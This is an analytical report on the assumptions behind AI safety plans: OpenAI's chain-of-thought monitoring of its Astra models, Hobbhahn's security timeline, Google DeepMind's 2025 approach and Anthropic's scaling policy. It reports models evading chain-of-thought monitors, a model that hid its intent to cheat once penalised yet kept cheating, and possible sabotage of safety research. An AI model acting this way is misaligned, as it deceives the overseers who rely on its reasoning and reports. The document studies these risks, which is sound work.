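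Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so tasks that require a lot of written reasoning should remain harder to hide. Most of the worrying results also come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid its monitors. In simulations of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also harder to monitor, so the lower count could mean that the monitor missed more. OpenAI's monitor could see actions as well as reasoning, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

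The trend may have continued since. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the next Astra model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He concludes that such monitoring has little value where it matters, or soon will, but accepts that monitors that also see actions can still catch particular sabotage attempts.

The assumption has not clearly failed, but it has weakened, mainly because models came to write less. Hobbhahn's signpost was a model that writes a lot in a language nobody understands. A company watching only for that could have read all of Astra's reasoning and concluded that nothing had changed. The Army's assumption about its forces in Europe failed in a similarly unexpected way.

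The case also complicates the contrast between clear technical signposts and equivocal political ones, because the technical evidence in 2025 and 2026 was about as mixed as RAND's evidence on the United Nations. OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. It did not give the limit in the system card, so outsiders can't tell whether a later model has crossed it, and the company can move it under commercial pressure.

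### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI's main shaping action is to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that decide a model's reward. It does this because of an experiment it ran in March 2025, which The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes. A model in training often wrote openly that it intended to cheat on a task. When researchers penalised these "bad thoughts", the model stopped revealing its intentions but continued to cheat. Rewarding reasoning for looking good therefore destroys the evidence of the model's intentions that makes the reasoning worth reading. Karnofsky foresaw the same problem with rewarding internal states that look honest.

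The policy proved hard to follow. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered this only after building an automated system to look for it. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agrees with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Because Redwood is independent, its agreement is stronger evidence than a second opinion from within OpenAI.

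The results for Astra show the limits of this shaping action. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of reasoning, and monitorability still fell. Hiding the reasoning from graders prevents one cause of failure, but does little about a model that needs less written reasoning.

Architecture may be another cause. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes researchers' alarm at Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before writing anything. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain the rise in controllability. But according to Inc. Russia, an OpenAI study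 of models from GPT-5 to Astra attributes the loss of transparency partly to architecture, along with training methods and attempts to save computing power. These claims are compatible, because a design could lead a model to write less without making it better at controlling what it does write.

If saving computing power is part of the cause, the remedy costs money. The same report says that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power. Hobbhahn proposed paying two to five times as much to make this trade. He admitted that his plan was inconsistent here, since a company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay for readable reasoning.

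A company is even less likely to make sacrifices for monitorability if its rivals don't. In the argument over Astra, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Pachocki had already supported something similar. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), he was one of about forty researchers who, in July 2025, asked developers to test monitorability, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI tested Astra and published the results, then released it on the grounds that it was better aligned than its predecessor. Published results are a better signpost for everyone, but companies would change what they build only if there were an agreed limit.

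### When would the security work have to start?

Hobbhahn writes that many of the security measures that matter when a company automates its own research may take a few years to develop, but might not feel necessary yet. They will exist in time only if the company acts with a lot of foresight. This fits RAND's warning-time test almost exactly. He doesn't work out any dates, but readers could do so from his timeline.

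The assumption is that the weights will be secure when an AI can first replace a top researcher. Hobbhahn's median date for that AI is 2027, and his earliest is the end of 2025. RAND's test uses the earliest plausible date, but the table also shows the last day of 2027, the most generous date consistent with his median. "A few years" is taken to mean three.

| Security measure | Time needed | Latest safe start, if the AI arrives at the end of 2025 | Latest safe start, if it arrives at the end of 2027 |
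|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt model files and tighten access | About two months | End of October 2025 | End of October 2027 |
| Develop the slower protections | Three years | End of 2022 | End of 2024 |
| Do everything recommended for SL5, the highest level | Probably more than three years | Before the end of 2022 | Before the end of 2024 |

The two-month figure is a guess based on OpenAI's experience in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. It strengthened them again for Astra with encryption and stricter access, and described the results in Astra's system card on 3 September. OpenAI may have begun some of this work earlier, in which case two months is too short.

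A signpost would give enough warning for encryption but not for the slower protections. In Hobbhahn's timeline, AI systems reach eight-hour tasks in 2026 and replace top researchers in 2027, so a company that waited for the eight-hour milestone would have roughly a year, and the slower protections take three. Theft may give no warning, since a thief can copy a file without removing it. Starting after a theft would be too late, because the company cannot make a thief give up every copy. The slower protections therefore fall under "consider now", and were already late when Hobbhahn published. If a company had begun them in January 2025, they would have been ready in January 2028, just too late even on the generous date.

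The three-month limit makes this worse, because a company that discovers the gap at the last moment can gain only three months when the work needs years more. Hobbhahn proposes triage and also wants security staff to get each new model about three months before its release, so that they can use it to find and fix weaknesses. Early access might shorten some of the work, but not by much if the delay comes from constructing buildings or replacing hardware.

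Companies also still had to improve their security. In the comments, one reader who had worked at Google argued that its security was better than the US government's. Another replied that Google's own safety framework put its current protection below the third of the five levels, one short of the level that Hobbhahn considers the minimum. The first reader thought this undervalued how well Google carries out ordinary security measures, and the two did not reach agreement.

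### The missing work on governments

The most important objection in the comments comes from Akash, who points out that the post assumes governments will not react in time, so AI companies and the researchers who influence them have to make things go well by themselves. He finds the assumption plausible, but objects that a plan based on it leaves out most of the work that could get the US government involved or make its involvement useful.

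Akash gives examples of what is missing. People could identify who would best explain the risks to senior officials, and have those people practise answering objections. They could help governments detect and respond to an AI emergency, and prepare detailed proposals for when politicians become much more worried. Companies could decide in advance what the others should do if one of them gained a lead that nobody could close. Some of these are shaping actions, and some are hedging actions against a sudden change in the political mood.

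He also thinks people should be much less certain that the government won't act within a few years. ChatGPT increased official interest in AI in a way that many had not expected, and the United States passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. An AI accident or a convincing demonstration might have a similar effect.

Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see somebody set this out in more detail. He said that writing his own post had helped him to prioritise, and that a similar piece with governance as the main lever might do the same for work on governments. He did not defend the assumption or revise his plan. This is a reasonable division of labour, since a technical researcher may have little to add on how to brief a senator. A company can't divide the work so easily, because its managers have to decide how much to spend on each kind of preparation, and they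 can't work that out from two separate plans.

The objection also understates how much the plan already depends on governments. In Hobbhahn's default scenario, the US government and military make it a clear priority to protect the leading AI project from spies and attackers. He also lists good international governance among the further conditions he hopes will hold. So his plan relies on a government that protects AI companies heavily while regulating them little. This could happen, since governments often protect an industry more readily than they restrain it, but someone would still have to persuade officials of the danger. Hobbhahn does ask for demonstrations that policymakers can understand, which is a start. By the warning-time test, the persuasion would have to come before the slower security work, which was already late.

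## Google DeepMind's 2025 safety approach and its stated assumptions

Hobbhahn thought a better version of his plan would make its assumptions explicit. On 2 April 2025, three months after his post, Google DeepMind published a 145-page plan with a section on its own assumptions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) explains how the company intends to prevent "severe harm", meaning incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity. It concentrates on misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm, and misalignment, in which an AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend. The plan is for AI that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

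The company wants two lines of defence against misalignment. It would train the model to have the right goals, and it would also monitor the model and restrict its access, as it would with an employee it did not trust. Shah and colleagues call the whole approach a research agenda with many open problems. Their assumptions explain why they chose these methods over others.

### The five assumptions

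Shah and colleagues assume that the *current paradigm continues*, meaning that developers will keep improving AI through more computing power and data, learning and search, and more efficient algorithms. They consider that this assumption could be wrong, either because progress stalls or because a different approach takes over.

Shah and colleagues doubt that AI progress will stall, pointing out that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone adoption at its peak. A 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that enough power, chips and data could plausibly exist by 2030 for a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. A report that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI also judged the bottlenecks likely to be surmountable, but it is hardly independent confirmation. Shah and colleagues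 also doubt that a different approach will displace current methods, citing the money and trained staff already committed to them and the lack of any mature alternative.

Nearly everything in the plan depends on this assumption, since the company intends to make AI safe by giving it good feedback during training. If progress stalls, the plan's failure does less harm because the danger also falls. If a new approach takes over, Shah and colleagues say they would need to "fundamentally reconsider". They define the paradigm broadly, though. Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on the assumptions section, told Daniel Filan (2025) in episode 45 of Filan's podcast AXRP that abandoning transformers would not break the assumption but uploading human brains would. Filan noted that a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more specific research.

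Shah and colleagues assume *no human ceiling*, meaning that AI will not stop improving when it reaches the level of the best people. The best chess program has an Elo rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, and AI has also surpassed people at Go and at predicting protein structures. They looked for a principled reason why more general systems should stop at the human level and found none. Because of this assumption, they want "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge AI. Debates between AIs, which Karnofsky also suggested, are one form of it. If AI did stop at the human level, people could do much more of the judging unaided.

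*Uncertain timelines* means that powerful AI might arrive by 2030 or much later. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 to 2047, and expert forecasts have a poor record. The company therefore prefers "anytime" methods, which it could quickly add to its existing process for building models. If powerful AI were certainly decades away, it would make sense to spend more on slower, more fundamental research, which the paper leaves out of scope.

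*Potential acceleration* means that AI might automate research, including AI research, and so speed up its own improvement. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety research would then need AI's help to keep up. If acceleration were impossible, people would have more time to find and fix problems.

Finally, *approximate continuity* is the assumption that general capabilities will not make large jumps when inputs such as computing power, data and research effort grow gradually. This lets the company test its safeguards as capabilities improve, and plan for the next few steps instead of for arbitrarily powerful AI. If the assumption were false, a model could gain dangerous abilities before anybody had built or tested defences against them.

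Shah and colleagues do not rank these assumptions, so the judgements in this table are original.

| Rank | Assumption | Load | Vulnerability before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approximate continuity | Very high: testing and the decision to defer some risks both need it | Moderate: a new training technique or way of using models could break it |
| 2 | Current paradigm continues | Very high: most of the methods need it | Low: the definition is broad and no rival approach is close |
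| 3 | Acceleration is possible | High: it decides who does the safety research | Low: it claims only that acceleration could happen |
| 4 | No human ceiling | High: it is the reason for amplified oversight | Very low: AI already exceeds people at some complex tasks |
| 5 | Timelines are uncertain | Moderate: it shifts money between quick and slow research | Low: only strong evidence of a long delay would break it |

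The bottom three assumptions widen the range of futures that Google DeepMind prepares for, so if one is wrong, the company has prepared for something that won't happen. The assumptions of continuity and the current paradigm narrow that range, so if either is wrong, the company could be unprepared. Continuity comes first because it is the less secure of the two.

### The case against large jumps

The general argument for continuity is that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve. Researchers divide the work into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one usually has a limited effect because the others then hold progress back. Shah and colleagues cite a historical search by Grace and colleagues. That search found several jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress on some measure, but Grace and colleagues concluded that the base rate of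 large jumps in AI is relatively low.

Language models provide more direct evidence. Their combined scores across many tasks have been fairly predictable. One study that extrapolated over a tenfold increase in computing power found errors of up to 20 percentage points, which is still a wide margin when deciding whether a model is dangerous. On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which accuracy rose from chance to more than 90 per cent between one model and the next. In their two examples, computing power had grown roughly tenfold or more between the models.

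Some apparent jumps may come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. If its success rate on each step rises from 80 to 95 per cent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11 per cent (0.8<sup>10</sup>) to 60 per cent (0.95<sup>10</sup>). The underlying skill improved smoothly, but the score leapt. (These numbers are an illustration.)

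Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is less reassuring than it sounds. An AI used for hacking has to complete the whole attack, so the measure that jumps is often the one that matters. They add that researchers may identify the smoother measure only after seeing the jump, too late for it to serve as a warning.

Google DeepMind also considers specific ways in which future AI capabilities might jump, and finds threshold effects the most compelling. For example, a model might become coherent enough to carry out long plans, and several abilities might then appear at once. Google DeepMind expects the impact to be small because other technologies also have thresholds but rarely progress in jumps.

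Because some surprises in model capabilities are inevitable, Google DeepMind gives three conditions for accepting them. A surprise must not be so large that a model goes from completely incapable to reliably capable in a single step. Surprises must not be too frequent to handle at reasonable expense. And a surprise must not be too general, since a model that suddenly excels at one skill will probably still lack others it needs to cause severe harm.

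Zvi Mowshowitz made the main published criticism in *On Google's Safety Plan*. He praises the company for writing down its assumptions but calls this assumption "scary as all hell". He thinks GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already looked like relatively discontinuous jumps from the outside, and he asks how large, frequent or general an advance would have to be to break the assumption. The three conditions partly address his question, but they include no numerical thresholds for when a manager should act.

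Zvi also argues that smooth progress in capability can produce sudden changes in behaviour. A model might gradually get better at deceiving people but start doing it only when it is good enough to succeed. The change would surprise the company even though progress was continuous as Shah and colleagues define it.

### When testing runs out of calendar time

Continuity limits how far capability can jump ahead of its inputs. It doesn't limit how fast the inputs grow, and if AI does the research, they could grow very fast. Shah and colleagues examine this possibility with a standard economic model of research:

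growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*<sup>−β</sup> × *I*<sup>λ</sup>

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *I* is research effort, and θ is a constant. A larger β means the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster, and a larger λ means extra effort helps more. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting this into the formula makes the growth rate proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>.

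What happens then depends on the ratio *r* = λ/β. If *r* is below 1, each improvement makes the next one come more slowly. If it is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and growth in the model has no upper limit. Erdil and colleagues, whose work Shah and colleagues use, had their best data on computer chess, where they estimated *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That is little more than one standard error from the threshold, so even this estimate can't establish that *r* is below 1. For other kinds of software, the median estimate was above 1, but not significantly.

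The model leaves out experiments, which use computing power and could slow progress. It also holds the stock of computers fixed, although companies are adding to it. Shah and colleagues claim only that runaway growth is plausible, and the evidence supports that claim.

Filan saw that this makes step-by-step testing difficult. In his example, a developer has safeguards that will work until research inputs double, and it starts on the next set when inputs have grown by a factor of 1.3. This schedule is feasible if people have months for each round, but not if they have days.

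By Shah and colleagues' figures, computing power for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, and algorithms double in efficiency about every eight months. Together, these trends double "effective" computing power about every 15 weeks. On Filan's schedule, the developer would have about nine weeks to design and test each new set of safeguards, or less than a week if progress became ten times faster.

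Filan asked whether AI would then have to do much of the safety work, and Albanie agreed that this was "a fairly foundational component" of the fast scenario. He said progress would have to stop if the company could not become confident enough in this arrangement. According to the paper, the approach is not primarily aimed at automating safety research. Albanie explained that the company's portfolio is diverse but would concentrate on automation if progress sped up.

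The continuity and acceleration assumptions are easier to accept separately than together. If both hold, the plan depends on either AI that can do trustworthy safety research or a company willing to stop.

### Signposts that disagree

Google DeepMind helped create one signpost for acceleration. Shah and Farquhar (2026), two leading members of its safety team, write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that they worked with Epoch AI on a way to measure overall AI capability, mainly to detect acceleration. This method now underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI says combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

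Growth in the index has sped up once. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, roughly when developers introduced reasoning models and did more reinforcement learning. Since September 2024 the rise has been steady, at 14 points a year by Epoch AI's later estimate. A lasting second doubling, to about 28 points a year, would be a reasonable signpost for runaway research. This has not happened. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year. Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167 in September, which brings the rate since GPT-5 to about 16.

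It would also take time to detect a doubling in the pace of progress from the index. Epoch's margin of error for Claude Fable 5 is about 3 points either way, and a doubled pace would take nearly three months to add that many extra points. By then, a developer on Filan's schedule would already be late with its next safeguards.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks very different. This benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation consists of game-like environments that people can solve without instructions. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent at the March release. The foundation's later posts report 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September.

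By the three conditions for an acceptable surprise, this rise was large but not general, because the index covering many benchmarks continued at its usual pace. On the same day, the foundation also tested Astra with tools OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working memory, and it scored 99.9 per cent. Shah and colleagues had warned about this kind of gap. If outsiders discover a much better way to use a model already on sale, many users could suddenly gain abilities that nobody tested for safety.

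ARC-AGI-3 may be a better signpost for a different part of the plan. Shah and colleagues postponed work on "goal drift", in which a model's goals change as it learns during use, partly because models were poor at learning new skills on the spot. They cited an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark as a test of that ability and wrote that developers should keep monitoring it. The 2026 scores are a reason to revisit the postponement, though doing well at unfamiliar games doesn't show that a model's goals change.

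Time horizons have also become hard to interpret. METR, which evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that limit. Albanie pointed out that METR's tasks need little background knowledge, so even below 16 hours the measure may miss one of AI's advantages, the ability to absorb a lot of background at once.

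Anthropic's figures suggest acceleration. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share.

These measures can disagree without any of them being wrong. Anthropic's figure measures an input, the research that AI does, whereas Epoch's index measures the resulting capability. AI may lead a lot of research without yet speeding it up much, perhaps because experiments still have to wait for computing time. The benefits may also take months to reach a released model. Or the index may fail to show an acceleration, because points near the top of its scale may be harder to gain than those lower down.

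None of the public signposts tests continuity directly either, and most are better suited to detecting acceleration. A direct test would compare a model's capability with the computing power, data and research effort that went into it. Outsiders rarely know all of these, but a developer knows them for its own models, so a company that relies on continuity should check its own records for unexpected jumps.

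### Preparing for a jump

A developer can make continuity more likely to hold. Shah and colleagues observe that very large jumps appear rare "particularly when measurements are taken at relatively close increments". The obvious shaping action is therefore to test models after each modest increase in computing power instead of after a tenfold one. The developer could also try new tools and prompting methods on its models before outsiders do. Both actions take time, so a developer in a race may be reluctant to do them.

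Hedging means planning for the opposite case, in which a training run has just produced a model far more capable than anyone expected. Zvi accepts that most planning can assume continuity, but wants a plan for this case too. Under that plan, someone at the company must have the authority to raise the alarm, and everyone must know what happens next. He wants firm commitments beforehand because there will be little time and great pressure to continue.

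RAND's warning-time test leads to the same conclusion. A jump in AI capabilities would come with little warning, so a stopping procedure belongs under "consider now". It also costs less than most hedges because it requires decisions more than equipment.

Other safeguards take longer to install. Shah and Farquhar give the example of probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Adding probes to Google's products was complex because they affect many parts of its systems, and the company's official safety policy helped staff start well before the probes were needed. This is the company's own account, but it shows why a developer can't leave every safeguard until a test finds a problem.

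### Assumptions outside the list

Albanie, who helped write the list of assumptions, told Filan that some of them had been implicit in the team's research. Spelling them out made him ask what evidence supported them and when the team should abandon them. He later moved more of his own work towards the fastest scenarios, including work on the security of model weights.

Readers may take an explicit list of assumptions to be complete. The paper's summary lists only four background assumptions and mentions in passing the assumption that the current paradigm will continue, although many of the plans could be inappropriate if it doesn't. Another assumption, which Zvi calls the sixth, appears only in a discussion of misuse. It is that dangerous abilities will arise in leading models from centralised development. If people could instead produce these abilities by combining several simple, easily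 copied systems, safeguards on one system would achieve little.

The plan also depends on safety research keeping up with capability research. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up both at roughly similar rates for the foreseeable future, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and creating datasets. They admit this may change, in which case they may have to invest more in using AI for safety. They leave the details to future work.

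In the plan's most ambitious stage, AI would take over safety research, and each generation of models would help to align the next. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that only the first line of defence, training an aligned model, makes this possible. Monitoring couldn't fully make up for a failure of that training. It might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but it can't make the model try its best, and people may find it hard to tell whether the model is sabotaging its research.

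The largest omission concerns rivals and governments. Shah and colleagues put governance out of scope, even though they call it "equally if not more important" than technical work. Three points suggest that the plan nevertheless assumes other developers will take similar precautions. Shah and colleagues write that if only one company blocks dangerous requests, a criminal can use another company's model. They also write that restraint may achieve little if an incautious rival races ahead. Albanie's answer to unsafe acceleration is to stop, which protects the public much less if others continue.

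RAND would probably call this assumption suppressed, because the planners knew about the problem and left it off their list. As with Hobbhahn's plan, it is reasonable to leave the problem to others, but the assumption was vulnerable from the start. On the day Google DeepMind published its approach, Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) described the Trump administration and many industry leaders as "hellbent" on beating China to AGI. A government with that aim might press a developer to continue when the developer's own test results meant it should stop.

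The plan also assumes that Google's own managers will follow it. A reader of Zvi's post suspected that the company would ignore or amend any published safety plan that conflicted with building the most capable AI, but offered no evidence about this one. Still, a research agenda doesn't bind anyone, and Shah and colleagues do not list their employer's willingness to follow it as an assumption.

### Changes since 2025

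Google DeepMind has kept the approach but changed some of its safety work. Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that the paper "remains the best place to read our overarching vision", and announced no change to its five assumptions.

The team has shifted its work towards shorter timelines. It used to avoid problems specific to current Gemini models because it considered those models poor guides to future risks. It now thinks current models probably resemble the ones that will substantially speed up AI research, so it works on aligning Gemini directly. One stated reason is to cover the possibility that near-future models will drive AI research themselves. This fits Albanie's description of a portfolio that concentrates as events develop.

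The team also gave up most of its work on one method of interpreting models' internal activity after mainly negative results, and published a separate plan for controlling AI that may be misaligned. It expects to rely on this control if it can no longer monitor models' chains of thought. Shah and Farquhar don't describe a procedure for halting development after an unexpected jump, or say what the company would do if rivals carried on. The company may have answers to both, since it doesn't publish most of its work on mitigations.

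## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its assumptions about rivals and governments

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, promised to stop making its AI more capable if its safeguards fell behind. The effect of such a promise depends on what everyone else does in the meantime, so Anthropic could not easily leave rivals and governments out of its plan, as Google DeepMind did. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026 and published its reasons, so outsiders can follow one political assumption from adoption to replanning. The company did not use assumption-based planning, and the sorting of its assumptions, signposts and hedges below is this report's own.

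### The promise of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modelled on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. Claude was then at level 2, which meant that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The policy left the higher levels mostly undefined.

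Each level had its own requirements for security and safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training, or delay a release, whenever it could not meet them. The procedure was as follows:

1. Test for the next level's abilities every three months, and each time "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better methods) grows fourfold.
2. Set the tests to trigger early, so that effective compute would have to grow about sixfold more before the model became dangerous.
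3. If a model triggers a test and the safeguards aren't ready, pause training and investigate.
4. Resume only if the test proves to have been too cautious, or once the next level's requirements exist and its security measures are in place.

Because the sixfold margin is larger than the fourfold interval, a model that just passed one test should still be safe at the next. This holds only if abilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, which is also Google DeepMind's continuity assumption.

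Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because that reasoning would lead to a race to the bottom. It allowed for substantially loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. This exception would not have covered competition from an ordinary commercial rival.

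### What the promise took for granted

Anthropic wrote down some of its assumptions in 2023. It acknowledged others only in 2026, when it explained how it had expected the policy to influence the world (Anthropic, 2026). Readers have to infer at least one more.

| Assumption | Evidence that Anthropic held it | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The company can afford to stop | Written in 2023, as a promise to manage its finances so that it could support a pause | Untested |
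| Other leading developers adopt similar policies | Written in 2023 as a wish | OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months |
| Tests show clearly when a model crosses a threshold | Acknowledged in 2026 | Failed |
| Governments are ready to help by the time the strictest safeguards are due | Acknowledged in 2026 as a hope | Failing |
| A pause is worthwhile even if others carry on | Inferred | Anthropic now doubts it |

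The argument for the last row is that Anthropic made its promise without asking anyone else to do the same. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's reply to the British government, says the company was adopting its policy unilaterally and describes the pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. But Anthropic may instead have expected governments to bind everyone before a pause became necessary, in which case it never had to decide whether pausing alone was worthwhile. The promise depended on either pausing alone being worthwhile or governments binding everyone first.

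The assumption in the second row held, but the promise still failed. Rivals published similar policies, but the plan needed them to be under an obligation to stop, which is much stronger. A planner who wrote down "rivals will follow our example" could have marked that assumption as met in early 2024 and missed the stronger one.

### What replaced it

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. For AI that could automate AI research, for example, those measures probably include security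 at about SL4, the level Hobbhahn treated as a minimum. Anthropic's own plan for such AI includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and published reports.

Some promises to delay survive, but they depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
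| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that its risks are contained | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A "highly capable" model was originally one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) instead gives two tests. Either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of progress has roughly doubled, plausibly because of automated research. The second test is not met if AI does much of the research but overall progress does not speed up.

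These promises leave out the case in which competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which is also the most likely case. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in late November that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would have to delay by at most about three months, whereas Karnofsky's Magma had a lead of between six months and two years.

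Anthropic gives three reasons for the change:

- Its tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Evidence this unclear was unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to act.
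- The political climate had turned against regulation, and Washington had made little progress on AI safety.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. RAND's report on protecting model weights describes SL5, its highest level, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

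Anthropic also argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore replanned before the failure it feared, unlike the military staffs in Rydmark's account. But it also gave up its promise to pause before anyone could see whether it would have kept it.

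### Honesty about constraints, or an excuse for others

The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing down, and the newsletter Transformer titled its article "The end of voluntary pauses". An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected some people to be upset but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

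Some critics had never trusted the promise. In an earlier online discussion, one called its presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause, and the critic did not expect Anthropic to pause while its safeguards were insufficient. Someone who held that view lost very little with version 3.0.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, narrowly sides with Anthropic. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

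GovAI welcomes two additions that make Anthropic more open, but notes that both rely largely on self-reporting. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets public goals and grades its own progress. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it met its goal of building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic compared the system with the people it pays to find such weaknesses, and judged the result itself. The second is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which outsiders must review in some circumstances.

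In 2023 Anthropic ruled out using rivals' dangerous models as an excuse for going ahead. It can now argue in its reports that going ahead is justified partly because other developers' systems pose much of the risk. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps oversee the company) must both approve the report. The change can be defended on the grounds that the argument is sometimes correct, and that a company will use it less freely if it has to make it in public and get two bodies to agree. But any developer in a close race can make the same argument, and each could be right that its own share of the risk is small while the total grows.

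### Warnings before 2026

Several signposts appeared in Anthropic's record of changes. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and dropped the sixfold margin because the science was too immature to establish how large a margin should be. In March 2025 it gave up its promise to define the tests for each level before building models of the level below. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its level 3 safeguards, it decided that the security standard need not cover sophisticated insiders.

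Anthropic explained each change, saying that rushed tests were worse, that dangerous abilities did not arrive in neat groups, and that theft by a few skilled employees was not the main danger at that level. It also added requirements, including a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. RAND found small and possibly innocent events like these very hard to interpret. But the October 2024 changes bear directly on the assumption that tests would give clear answers, and Anthropic made them 16 months before it said publicly that this assumption had failed.

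The political warnings were easier to see. In January 2025, Hobbhahn was already planning for a race without major new laws, and that April Axios reported that the Trump administration was determined to beat China. A planner at Anthropic who kept a record of these warnings would have had about a year's notice.

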